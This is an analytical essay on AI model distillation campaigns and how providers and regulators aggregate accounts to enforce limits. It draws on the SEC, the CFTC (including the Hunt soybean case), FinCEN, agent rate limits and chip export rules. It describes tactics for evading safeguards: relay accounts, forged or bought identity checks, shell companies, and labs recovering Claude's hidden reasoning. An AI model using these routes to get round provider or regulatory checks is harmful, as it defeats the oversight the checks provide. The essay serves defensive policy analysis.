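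On 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (named as Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies recommended that AI companies detect suspicious accounts, compare activity with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

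The advisory suggests watching for subscriptions with unusually high use for their price and for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. These signs should help find the premium subscriptions that, according to the agencies, Chinese companies buy in bulk and share among developers. They would be less useful for finding accounts that make six requests a day.

Some of the advisory's details cannot be right. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and the advisory dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have combined several versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error makes it harder to tell which models' outputs they think DeepSeek used to train each of its own.

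In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) expects that government efforts to disrupt the relay market will have little effect, because the market is so profitable and serves many customers besides AI labs. He thinks direct action against particular companies is more promising. Such action against Alibaba would raise L, the loss from getting caught, in the cost condition, because Alibaba has American investors and business operations at stake. However, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current US export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation at scale. Uren adds that in June the government held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

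### Verifying customers

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. It requires the check when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for the educational, security research and startup programs that fraudsters most often exploited.

Relay suppliers can respond to identity checks with forged documents and deepfakes, or by recruiting real people. According to Qian, recruiters travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to find people willing to complete the check in person. She points to a black market that sold, for under $30, identities verified by Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to confirm that each person is unique.

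If an identity for verifying a Claude account cost $30, nobody would buy one to resell $5 of free credit for 50 cents. But a reseller who divides a $200 subscription among several customers might absorb the cost, especially if the account lasted several months. Identity checks are therefore probably better at stopping free-credit farming than at stopping relays altogether. Anthropic also doesn't check everyone, and Qian writes that she could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering a check.

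Business accounts can also hide their owners. MiniMax's relay belonged to a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, so checking that the company was properly registered would not have revealed who was behind it. Anthropic can apply its ownership rule only if it can find the owner. A later section considers whose accounts to add together.

### Changing what each account receives

Another approach is to make pooled outputs less useful. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński et al., 2023) presents such a defence for encoders, models that turn an image or other input into a long list of numbers. Similar inputs get similar lists, so customers can use the lists for tasks such as sorting photographs. A thief can send an encoder a wide variety of inputs and train a copy on the results.

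B4B divides the space of possible results into regions, or "buckets", and tracks how many each account has reached. Someone sorting pictures of dogs should stay within a small part of the space, while someone copying the encoder has to explore most of it. As an account covers more of the space, B4B lowers the quality of the results it returns to that account, for example by adding noise.

A thief could try to avoid this penalty by dividing the space equally among ten accounts. B4B therefore transforms the results differently for each account. If the lists contained only two numbers, for example, one account might receive (3, 4) for a photograph, while another, whose results B4B rotates by 90 degrees, receives (−4, 3). Rotation doesn't change the distances between photographs, so both customers can still sort their pictures. But a thief who combines the two sets of results will find them inconsistent.

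The thief could send the same inputs through both accounts to work out how their results relate. If the results are lists of 2,048 numbers related by a general linear transformation, this takes about 2,048 shared inputs, and more if the results are noisy. That is three times as many requests as the average account made in the February campaigns. Every extra identity requires this fixed number of additional requests, which an honest customer with one account never has to make.

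In experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that B4B made copying an encoder inefficient while legitimate customers could still use its outputs. This approach would be hard to apply to a chatbot because its answers have to be readable and correct for everyone. If two accounts receive differently worded solutions to the same programming problem, both solutions can be good training examples.

Instead, Anthropic now withholds the full text of Claude's internal reasoning and gives only a summary, which makes the transcripts less useful to distillers for training. Opening more accounts doesn't help because this applies to every account. However, Anthropic found that some labs still recovered the full reasoning. It added a further protection with Claude Fable 5.1, but only for new API accounts, which may make older accounts more valuable to a relay.

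The advisory's proposal to alter answers to suspected distillers carries more risk for honest customers. A programmer flagged by mistake might receive slightly worse code without knowing why, and could hardly appeal a decision the company had kept secret. A relay's ordinary customers would get the altered answers too. According to the agencies, Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they collect to look for such countermeasures.

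### The dispute over distillation

Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the June letter. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports the same for the September accusations. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who described the accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Anthropic also accused SenseTime less than three months later.

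Tian also argued that distillation is a standard technique across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate in itself, and AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects that these labs used its model without permission, through false accounts and in breach of its terms. Critics reply that Anthropic also trained on other people's work. PC Gamer notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books, though a court ruled that training on copyrighted material was fair use.

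It is harder to establish how much the labs gained. Anthropic wrote in February that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and the US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of their development. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also supports export controls on chips, and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

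The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a lab gained from distillation. Zhipu made more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, mostly to clean up outputs it had already distilled, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, so distillation on this scale could plausibly have helped them a great deal. Measuring how much it helped would require retraining one of their models without Claude's outputs and comparing the results.

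## How financial regulation adds up accounts by owner and controller

MiniMax used a shell company to hide its relay, and traders and bank customers have long used companies, relatives and people paid to lend their names in the same way. US financial regulators respond by choosing an aggregation unit, the party whose accounts they add together before applying a threshold. The unit differs between stock trading, futures and cash transactions because the thresholds have different purposes.

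| | Stock trading | Futures positions | Cash at banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) |
| Accounts count together if | one person decides what they trade | one person controls them or owns at least 10%, or the holders agree to act together | the bank knows the cash is moving for the same person |
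| Going over the threshold leads to | registration | a violation | a report by the bank |

### Making large traders visible

The SEC adopted Rule 13h-1 in July 2011 to identify who was behind heavy trading in US stocks. The rule does not limit how much anyone may trade. *Large trader reporting* (2015), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a large trader as anyone who exercises investment discretion over one or more accounts, directly or through people they control, and whose combined trades reach a set level. That level is 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. Investment discretion is the authority to decide what an account buys and sells, so a manager can count as a large trader without owning any of the money in the accounts.

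Suppose a manager controls four accounts at four brokers, and each account trades 600,000 shares of a $5 stock in one day. Each account is well below both daily thresholds, but together they trade 2.4 million shares, so the manager has to register. This is true even if two of the accounts bought and the other two sold, because traders must add purchases and sales together rather than subtract one from the other, as the lawyer Cydney Posner explains.

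The manager files a form with the SEC, receives an identification number, and gives it to all four brokers along with a list of the accounts it covers. When the SEC asks the brokers for their records, it can match the trades. SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) also lets a parent company register for its whole group, with suffixes on the number to tell the parts of the group apart.

These rules rely on traders to register themselves. As a check, brokers have recordkeeping, reporting and monitoring duties, which Mondaq's *SEC Release Adopts New Rule 13h-1 and Form 13H* summarizes. They must watch for "unidentified large traders", meaning customers they know, or have reason to know, should have registered. But a broker judges this from the trades it handles, and each broker in the example handles only 600,000 shares. If one broker held all four accounts, it could add them up, provided they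 shared a name or taxpayer number. If the manager put each account in a different company's name, the broker might see four separate customers with modest trading.

Honest traders have little reason to go to that trouble, because registering requires some paperwork but doesn't stop them from trading. Someone who plans to manipulate a price has much more to gain from staying anonymous. It is hard to say how many large traders never register, because the SEC would have to identify them first.

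### Capping futures positions

The CFTC goes further and caps the positions themselves. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as soybeans, at a fixed price on a later date. A speculator with enough contracts may be able to move the price. When Congress was debating limits after the First World War, Herbert Hoover argued that small speculative trades neutralize each other, and that manipulation is possible "only when a preponderant amount is handled by one hand" (quoted in the CFTC's *Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History*).

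One trader can hold many accounts, so a limit on each account would do little to restrict the trader's total position. Under the CFTC's rule (17 CFR 150.4), traders must add together the positions in every account whose trading they control or in which they own 10% or more. They must also include the positions of anyone they act with under an "express or implied agreement", in the words of a CFTC release.

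Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts. A trader holds 600, manages her brother's account, which holds 300, and owns 15% of a company that holds 200. All three positions count toward her total of 1,100, so she is over the limit even though each account is well below it. The agreement test would also apply to two unrelated traders who held 600 contracts each and had agreed to act together. Adding up accounts by owner alone would miss them, but the agreement test requires proof that they agreed.

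These tests could also combine the positions of people who trade independently. A fund may give money to several outside managers, who choose their own trades and sometimes bet against each other. The CFTC therefore exempts certain positions run by an independent account controller. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the controller to make all trading decisions without the fund's day-to-day direction. The fund may keep only the minimum control it needs to meet its fiduciary responsibilities and supervise the trading.

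The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) set out a similar exemption for a company that owns 10% or more of another trading firm. The two must trade independently and not know each other's trading decisions. According to a CFTC staff letter, a senior officer must certify that they meet the conditions.

The exemptions rely on firms to keep their trading desks independent. An exchange can ask for proof, according to CME Group's *Position Limits*, but an outsider can't easily tell whether two desks are secretly coordinating or just happen to have the same opinion.

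### The Hunt family's soybeans

In 1977 the CFTC sued the Hunts, a Texas oil family, for exceeding the soybean futures limit of three million bushels for any person or group acting together. The Seventh Circuit's appeal judgment, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al* (1979), describes how they exceeded the limit.

The brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt entered the market in mid-1976, and by August each had reached the limit. By January 1977 each held three million bushels for March delivery, having bought almost the same amounts at almost the same times. Over the next six weeks each made eight more trades, on the same days, through the same broker and at nearly identical prices. An employee of the family's energy company prepared statements that combined their holdings.

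With both brothers at the limit, Bunker Hunt ordered 750,000 bushels in his son's name on 25 February. On 3 March he ordered another 750,000, split equally among accounts he had opened for his three daughters. The children had no part in opening the accounts or placing these first orders. They did not have enough money in the bank to pay for the orders, so their father advanced them the money without interest. Herbert Hunt and his wife transferred their interests in a company, Hunt Holdings, to their three sons. One of them, Douglas, then bought soybeans for himself and for the company, partly with money from his father.

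By 14 April the family held 23.7 million bushels across the three delivery months, nearly eight times the limit. The CFTC's complaint named the two brothers, five children and one company. With separate allowances, these eight could have held 24 million bushels between them, only slightly more than the family already held.

The appeals court agreed that the positions should be counted together. It also held that the CFTC did not need to prove that the Hunts had meant to exceed the limit or influence prices. A violation occurs as soon as the combined positions of people acting in concert exceed the limit.

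The evidence against the brothers was unusually good. They had used their own names and, as Chief Judge Markey pointed out in a partial dissent, reported all their trades to the CFTC on time. Their combined statements and transfers of money also linked the accounts. Making that link would have been much harder if they had used strangers' names, several brokers and less regular timing.

Enforcement was also slow. The CFTC alleged that the Hunts had been over the limit since at least 17 January, but it did not sue until 28 April, and the family kept the disputed positions until the contracts expired. A ruling like this may deter later traders, but it would come far too late to damp a cascade of automated trades.

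It was also unclear what the Hunts would lose. The trial judge declared that they had broken the law but refused to forbid further violations or make them give up their profits. In the cost condition, a declaration alone leaves L, the loss from getting caught, close to zero. The appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have granted the CFTC's injunction and that a judge could take the illegal profits. But it sent the question of profits back to the trial judge, because the CFTC had not suggested what to do with the money and it was hard to work out how much had come from the excess positions. Markey thought this calculation was impossible.

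Markey also noted that the Hunts' combined statements had helped prove they were trading together, yet the family would now need such statements to keep its total below three million bushels. He thought the Hunts could honestly have believed they were within the rules, since the trial judge had called this "the first clear cut application" of the limit to family trading. However, the U.S. Department of Agriculture (1969) had earlier tried to apply the limits to family trading, accusing members of the Kent family of exceeding them under a common trading plan in 1965 and 1966.

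### Adding up cash

US law doesn't limit how much cash customers may deposit, but their bank must file a report if they deposit or withdraw more than $10,000 in a day. FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, collects these reports for law enforcement. Since 1987, banks have also had to treat several transactions as one if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Deposits and withdrawals count separately, so someone who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 does not trigger a report.

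Suppose somebody has $27,000 in cash and deposits $9,000 at each of three branches of the same bank. If the bank knows that one person made all three deposits, it must file one report for $27,000. The same applies if three friends make the deposits on that person's behalf and the bank knows it. But if the person uses three different banks, each bank sees only its own $9,000 deposit and has no others to add to it.

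Federal law makes it a crime, called structuring, to split cash transactions in order to avoid a report, even if the money is legal and no bank has failed in its duties. Prosecutors have to prove why the person split the cash. The CFTC did not have to prove the Hunts' purpose, because their total was itself illegal. A total of $27,000 in cash is legal, so only purpose distinguishes someone who is structuring from a shop that takes in $9,000 a day.

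Banks must file a separate report on suspicious activity, including transactions that seem designed to stay below the threshold. Three deposits of $9,000 may therefore attract more attention than one of $27,000.

Most cash reports go unread. Financial institutions filed about 167 million between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's search system. Some agencies also download the reports to their own systems. In 2023, agencies looked at less than 3% of the decade's reports, counting both methods. A report can still be useful years later if an investigator searches for a name that appears in it.

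Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) say bank reports are very useful. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*, the agency's cases that used them between 2023 and 2025 had a 98% conviction rate and led to more than $450 million in forfeitures. Those figures cover other bank reports as well as cash reports, and they do not show how the cases would have gone without the reports. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that only 9.2% of IRS investigations began with a cash report. The two claims are compatible, since a report may help in an investigation that began for another reason.

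The number of reports is large partly because the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90%. Some banks told GAO that the rules for combining transactions were unclear, and some investigators said that large combined reports on unrelated people were no use to them.

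In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties urged FinCEN to raise the cash reporting threshold (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). FinCEN had tried to lower it for some businesses near the Mexican border to hinder drug cartels, but an appeals court kept that order on hold the same month because FinCEN had probably broken the rules for making regulations (Welsch 2026, *Ninth Circuit upholds block on FinCEN US-Mexico border cash reporting rule*). A lower threshold forces people who structure their deposits to make more of them, but it also produces many more reports about honest customers.

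### Nominees, shell companies and master accounts

Regulators can add up accounts only if they know which ones belong together. A trader can hide the link by using a nominee, a person who holds an account for somebody else. The CFTC's control test still applies to whoever gives the orders, but the regulator needs evidence of that control, such as shared money or matching trades. Using a nominee can also be risky, because a stranger whose name is on a large soybean position might keep the profits. This may be one reason the Hunts used their children.

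A shell company, which has no real business of its own, avoids that risk because its owner stays in charge. It also has its own name and taxpayer number, so a trader with four shell companies can open four accounts, each under a different name and number.

A foreign bank may trade in the United States for all of its clients through a single account. The American broker sees only the bank, and secrecy laws in the bank's home country may prevent it from naming its clients. A trader who spreads orders over four such banks may not appear in any American broker's records.

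Master accounts can have the same effect without a foreign bank. A trading firm opens a master account with a broker and gives each of its traders a sub-account. The broker may know only the firm. Suppose 40 independent traders each buy 100,000 shares in a day. The master account shows 4 million shares, twice the SEC's daily threshold, though none of the traders came near it. Then suppose one person trades 600,000 shares through a sub-account at each of four such firms. The total of 2.4 million makes that person a large trader, but the brokers see the trades mixed with other people's in four master accounts.

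If a broker caps a firm's master account, 40 real traders have to share one allowance. If it caps each sub-account, the firm can invent traders and collect an allowance for each, like a customer who creates ten API keys. To avoid both problems, the broker has to know who controls each sub-account, and it usually relies on the firm to report this truthfully.

### The American ownership register

A register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or profit from companies, would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. Congress created one in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Companies had to give FinCEN the name, birth date, address and identity document number of anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026).

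The choice of percentage matters. Someone with 15% of a trading company is above the CFTC's 10% threshold but would not appear in the register unless they also had substantial control. Nor would any of five partners with 20% each. (Anthropic's ownership rule has a higher threshold still, a majority stake.)

The register opened in January 2024. In March 2025, before it was in full use, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, which cut the number that had to report from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this "a victory for common sense and American small businesses" and said it would not compromise national security (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

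Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. Foreigners can therefore stay out of the register by forming an American company, and Americans do not have to appear in it. Many foreign companies may also be ignoring the rule. In March 2026 FinCEN held about 16.4 million reports, of which about 15,000 came from foreign companies. An estimated 124,000 companies are still covered, so roughly one in eight has reported, though that estimate could be too high.

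FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected about Americans, by February 2027 according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). On 27 October 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and save the data. They argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly all the companies Congress meant to cover, and that the deletion would violate federal record-keeping rules, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

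State law fills very little of the gap. Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026) notes that New York is the only state with its own reporting law, which took effect in January 2026. The state's guidance applies it only to limited liability companies formed under foreign law.

There is little evidence on whether the full register would have worked. FinCEN gave six law enforcement agencies access in a pilot program, but their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and mostly stayed low. Three agencies had left by early 2026. FinCEN blames lawsuits and changes to the rules. The register was also incomplete when searches fell, because most companies had until January 2025 to file. It is hard to tell how much investigators would have used a complete register with a secure future.

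In any case, ticket sellers and AI companies could not have used the register to check their customers, because it was never public. Only government agencies and, with a company's consent, financial institutions could obtain information from it.

### Privacy and cost

Access to ownership data is restricted partly because disclosing it can harm the people it describes. When the CFTC sued the Hunts, it also published their soybean positions. Other traders can profit from knowing that somebody holds a very large position and will eventually have to sell. The trial judge temporarily barred the CFTC from publishing more, and the Hunts sought damages. The appeals court dismissed their claims because the law allowed the CFTC to publish details of trading it judged disruptive. A leak from a register of company owners would put many more people at risk, since the register contains the home addresses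 of small business owners who have done nothing to attract a regulator's attention.

The other main objection is cost. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), members of Congress told FinCEN in June 2026 that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind the cash reports, costs the financial sector $59 billion a year. This figure covers far more than cash reports, and the lawmakers were arguing for lighter rules. They also complained that firms spend the money protecting themselves from liability instead of finding criminals.

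Without a register of American companies, the main remaining check on their owners is the one banks do when a business opens an account. On 19 November 2026 FinCEN proposed relaxing this check too, so that banks and brokers would no longer have to collect and verify the same ownership information each time an existing business customer opened another account. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, gives FinCEN's estimate that businesses open about 5.46 million accounts a year at the 14,554 institutions covered. Much of the repeated checking is probably wasted, since most companies have the same owners from one account to the next. But someone who bought a company with an existing bank account might be able to open several more before the bank learned of the new owner.

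## Limiting the user, operator, developer or compute owner

Banks and brokers combine accounts that have the same owner or controller. For an AI agent, that could be the customer who sets the task, the operator who runs the agent, the developer who trained the model, or the compute owner who supplies the hardware. A website that wants to cap agents could total the requests linked to any one of the four.

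Suppose a website allows 10 requests a minute per unit. An operator runs 25 agents for each of its 200 customers. The developer of the agents' model supplies 20 such operators, all of which rent their machines from one cloud company. The site has no other visitors who use that developer or that cloud company.

| The website counts each | Limit for one operator, per minute | Limit for all 20 operators, per minute | Average for each customer |
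|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 250 requests a minute |
| Customer | 2,000 | 40,000 | 10 requests a minute |
| Operator | 10 | 200 | one request every 20 minutes |
| Developer | a share of 10 | 10 | one request every 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Compute owner | a share of 10 | 10 | one request every 6 hours 40 minutes |

### The user

If the website caps each customer at ten requests a minute, a customer's 25 agents share those ten, and starting more agents doesn't raise the total. The operator can easily count by customer because it bills each one and knows which agents belong to whom. The website may see only requests from the operator's servers, in which case it depends on the operator to label each request by customer.

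If each customer is limited to ten requests a minute, an operator that invents 200 more customers gets another 2,000 requests a minute. A real customer can also open an account with each of the 20 operators and make 200 requests a minute, and no single operator would see the total. The limit can also be too strict, for example when the customer is a company whose 1,000 employees all share the ten requests.

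In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose tying each agent's code to a responsible user and to an accountable identity on a blockchain. They worry that agents will otherwise forge identities or replace their code to escape responsibility. Their evidence on identity and reputation is a prototype's running costs and simulations of the reputation system. Someone who obtained two accountable identities would presumably still get two allowances.

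### The operator

Websites can identify operators more easily, especially those that have signed a contract or pay for access. An operator limited to ten requests a minute in total gains nothing by adding agents or inventing customers. But if it has 200 unrelated customers, they must share those ten requests, and one busy customer can use them all in a few seconds. The customers would do better to run their own agents, because together they could then make 2,000 requests a minute. The operator could also split into ten companies and get 100 requests a minute.

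Operators therefore need larger allowances than individual customers, so AI companies raise the limits of established accounts. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, its API limits apply to organizations and their projects, not to individual users. An organization that has bought $5 of credit can send the Astra, Sol and Terra models 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute. After $500 of purchases, the limits rise to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens.

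Three new organizations could match the larger request limit with $15 of credit in total. Matching the token limit would take 40 organizations, and matching the monthly spending limit, which rises from $500 to $200,000, would take 400. An honest customer with that much work would soon buy $500 of credit anyway, so it has little reason to split its work among several organizations.

Anthropic also limits each organization as a whole. Anthropic's *Rate limits* adds that new organizations may start with lower limits while they build a history, partly to prevent fraud.

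Google applies its Gemini API limits to each project, so ten keys in one project share one allowance. But a customer can create several projects. A reply to Hardev_Sra in *Are the Gemini API limits per project/account or per key?* recommends this when different uses need different limits, because each project has its own quota. The limit therefore controls one application's traffic better than it controls the customer's total. However, a project's access to higher tiers does depend on how much the customer has paid in total through the linked billing account.

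### The developer

A limit on the developer could help when agents act alike because they run the same model. For example, a faulty update might make one developer's agents reload a page over and over. The developer's 4,000 customers may have nothing else in common, and each may stay within a personal limit, but a developer limit would cap the agents' combined requests.

In ordinary use this limit would be unfair, because the 20 operators may be competitors and whichever sent its requests first could shut out the rest. A developer limit is therefore better suited to emergencies, at a level far above normal traffic.

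A cap on each developer is hard to enforce. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see which organization is using it, but not necessarily what the organization's agents then request from websites. The website may have only the agent's own description of its model, which the operator can change. If the operator has downloaded an open model and runs it privately, the developer sees nothing. An operator could also divide its agents among models from four developers and use four allowances.

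### The compute owner

A cloud company knows who rents its machines and how many they use. If a large fleet of agents needs a lot of hardware, the company can notice it no matter how many names the operator gives the agents. But an agent that calls its model through an API needs little hardware of its own, so the amount of hardware rented doesn't reliably indicate how many web requests the agents make.

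An operator can also avoid a limit on one cloud company by renting from two. Such a limit groups the operator with all of the company's other tenants, including those that have nothing to do with AI agents. The compute owner is a much better unit when the aim is to limit computation itself, as in some export controls.

### Nested limits

A website can use nested limits, accepting a request only if the user, the operator and the developer that supplies the model all have enough allowance left.

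Suppose the limits are 10 requests a minute per customer, 400 per operator and 4,000 per provider. When a request arrives, the website checks all three counters. If each has room, it adds one to each and accepts the request. Otherwise it refuses the request. The most that the 20 operators can send together is

min(4,000, 20 × min(400, 200 × 10)) = 4,000 requests a minute

An operator that claims to have 2,000 customers instead of 200 still gets only 400 requests, so it can cheat its own customers but not the website. The website therefore needs to identify operators reliably, but it can tolerate some false customer labels. The website still can't stop a person with accounts at all 20 operators from making 200 requests a minute. Also, 40 busy customers can use up their operator's 400 requests, so somebody has to divide those requests among all 200 customers.

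Each request has to carry labels for the provider, the operator and the customer, along with proof that the operator issued them, such as a digital signature. All 25 of a customer's agents must carry the same customer label, and it must not change within the period that the limit covers, because a new label would bring a new allowance. The label can be a random code instead of the customer's name, and the operator can use a different code for each website so that websites cannot combine their records about a customer. However, random codes also hide when one person is using several operators.

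AI companies already use parts of this design. Anthropic lets an organization divide its use into workspaces with their own limits, but the organization's limit applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. In Anthropic's example, an organization with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. A workspace without its own limit inherits the organization's, according to Anthropic's *Rate Limits API*. Each response shows which workspace the request counted against.

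The organization's limit matters even more at OpenAI, where an organization can create up to 2,000 projects by default, according to *Managing projects in the API platform*. If OpenAI limited only projects, one organization could get up to 2,000 separate allowances. A sample error message in *Multiple Apps with Separate API Keys Under One OpenAI Account* names both the project and the organization, so the customer can tell where the request failed. OpenAI can also reject requests from a customer within its limits if the model is overloaded.

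OpenAI leaves per-user limits to its customers, advising them to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their users. It also counts failed requests toward its per-minute limit, so an agent that retries constantly can keep itself locked out. Google's *Rate limits and quotas*, for the app-building service Firebase, describes a per-user limit and a project limit that covers every app and internet address using the project.

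### Customer checks and rented chips

Cloud companies can add up a customer's machines only if they know who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. According to the National Law Review, providers would have needed a written identification program. They and their foreign resellers would also have had to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

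The Commerce Department has since required customer checks for some chip exports. Under a January 2026 rule from its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the company receiving the chips must screen the people who will use them remotely. The export license applicant must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

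Until November 2026, however, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not treated cloud computing as an export since at least 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a change meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions.

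The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to or for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip with a TPP of about 15,800.

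Because the rule depends on the renter's ultimate parent, a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS already applied this test to chip exports, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The words "to or for" should also cover an independent middleman who rents the chips on a Chinese company's behalf.

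For suppliers, the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share work and data as a single system. A threshold for each building would have been easy to avoid. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart and presents them to customers as one cluster.

Suppose two linked sites each provide 8 million TPP to Chinese customers. Their combined 16 million is over the threshold, but if the owner separates them, each is under it. A Chinese company could also rent 11 million TPP from each of three unconnected cloud companies. It would then have 33 million, almost three times the threshold, and apparently none of the suppliers would need a license.

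Training one large model requires chips to exchange data frequently, so unconnected sites are much less useful for it than for answering users' questions or running many small experiments. The rule may therefore hinder large training runs more than other uses of rented chips.

It may also merge unrelated customers. If five Chinese companies each rent 3 million TPP from one data center, their total is 15 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves such customers, which implies the threshold counts them together. Wiley's summary instead refers to power provided to "an entity", which would leave all five below the threshold.

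Data centers cannot avoid the rule by changing customers after the chips arrive, because it also covers later changes of use. Those already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a license, so it is too early to tell how many will separate their sites or send customers elsewhere.

An earlier American plan would have been easier to evade in one respect. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exemption from January 2025 that let each recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, so ten recipients could have received ten times as much. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile also limited the share of computing power that large approved data center companies could place abroad, but that limit counted chips owned by all of a company's parents and subsidiaries. BIS announced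 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan and has since repealed most of it, so there is little evidence of how either limit would have worked.

### Splitting a training run

Some rules regulate the model instead of the hardware. The January 2025 plan required a license to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

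Suppose a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations and its developer divides the work equally among four cloud companies. Each company performs 0.75 × 10^26 operations, which is below the threshold, but the total is above it, so the developer would need the export license. Only the developer can easily see this, because each cloud company knows about only a quarter of the work.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes a plan that told cloud companies to be wary when helping certain foreign-owned customers train a model above the threshold. Like the 2024 reporting proposal, this would have worked poorly for a split training run unless the cloud company knew the run's total compute. A government could ask all cloud companies to report large rentals, then add them up by customer. It would also have to identify each customer's parent company, because otherwise a developer could split its rentals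 among four subsidiaries.

Companies can also split a run over time. One might train a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and sell it to another, which trains it further with the same number. Training the finished model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations, but neither company exceeded the threshold. The EU's 2024 AI Act partly avoids this problem by applying its threshold to the cumulative computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, from 2025, counts a developer's later fine-tuning along with the original run.

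Distillation is harder to count because a small model trained on a large model's answers benefits from the computation that went into the large one. If the rule ignores that computation, a lab could gain some of the large model's abilities while staying below the threshold. If the rule includes it, a lab that distills another company's model needs to know how much computation that company used, which the company may keep secret.

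### Ownership, control and benefit

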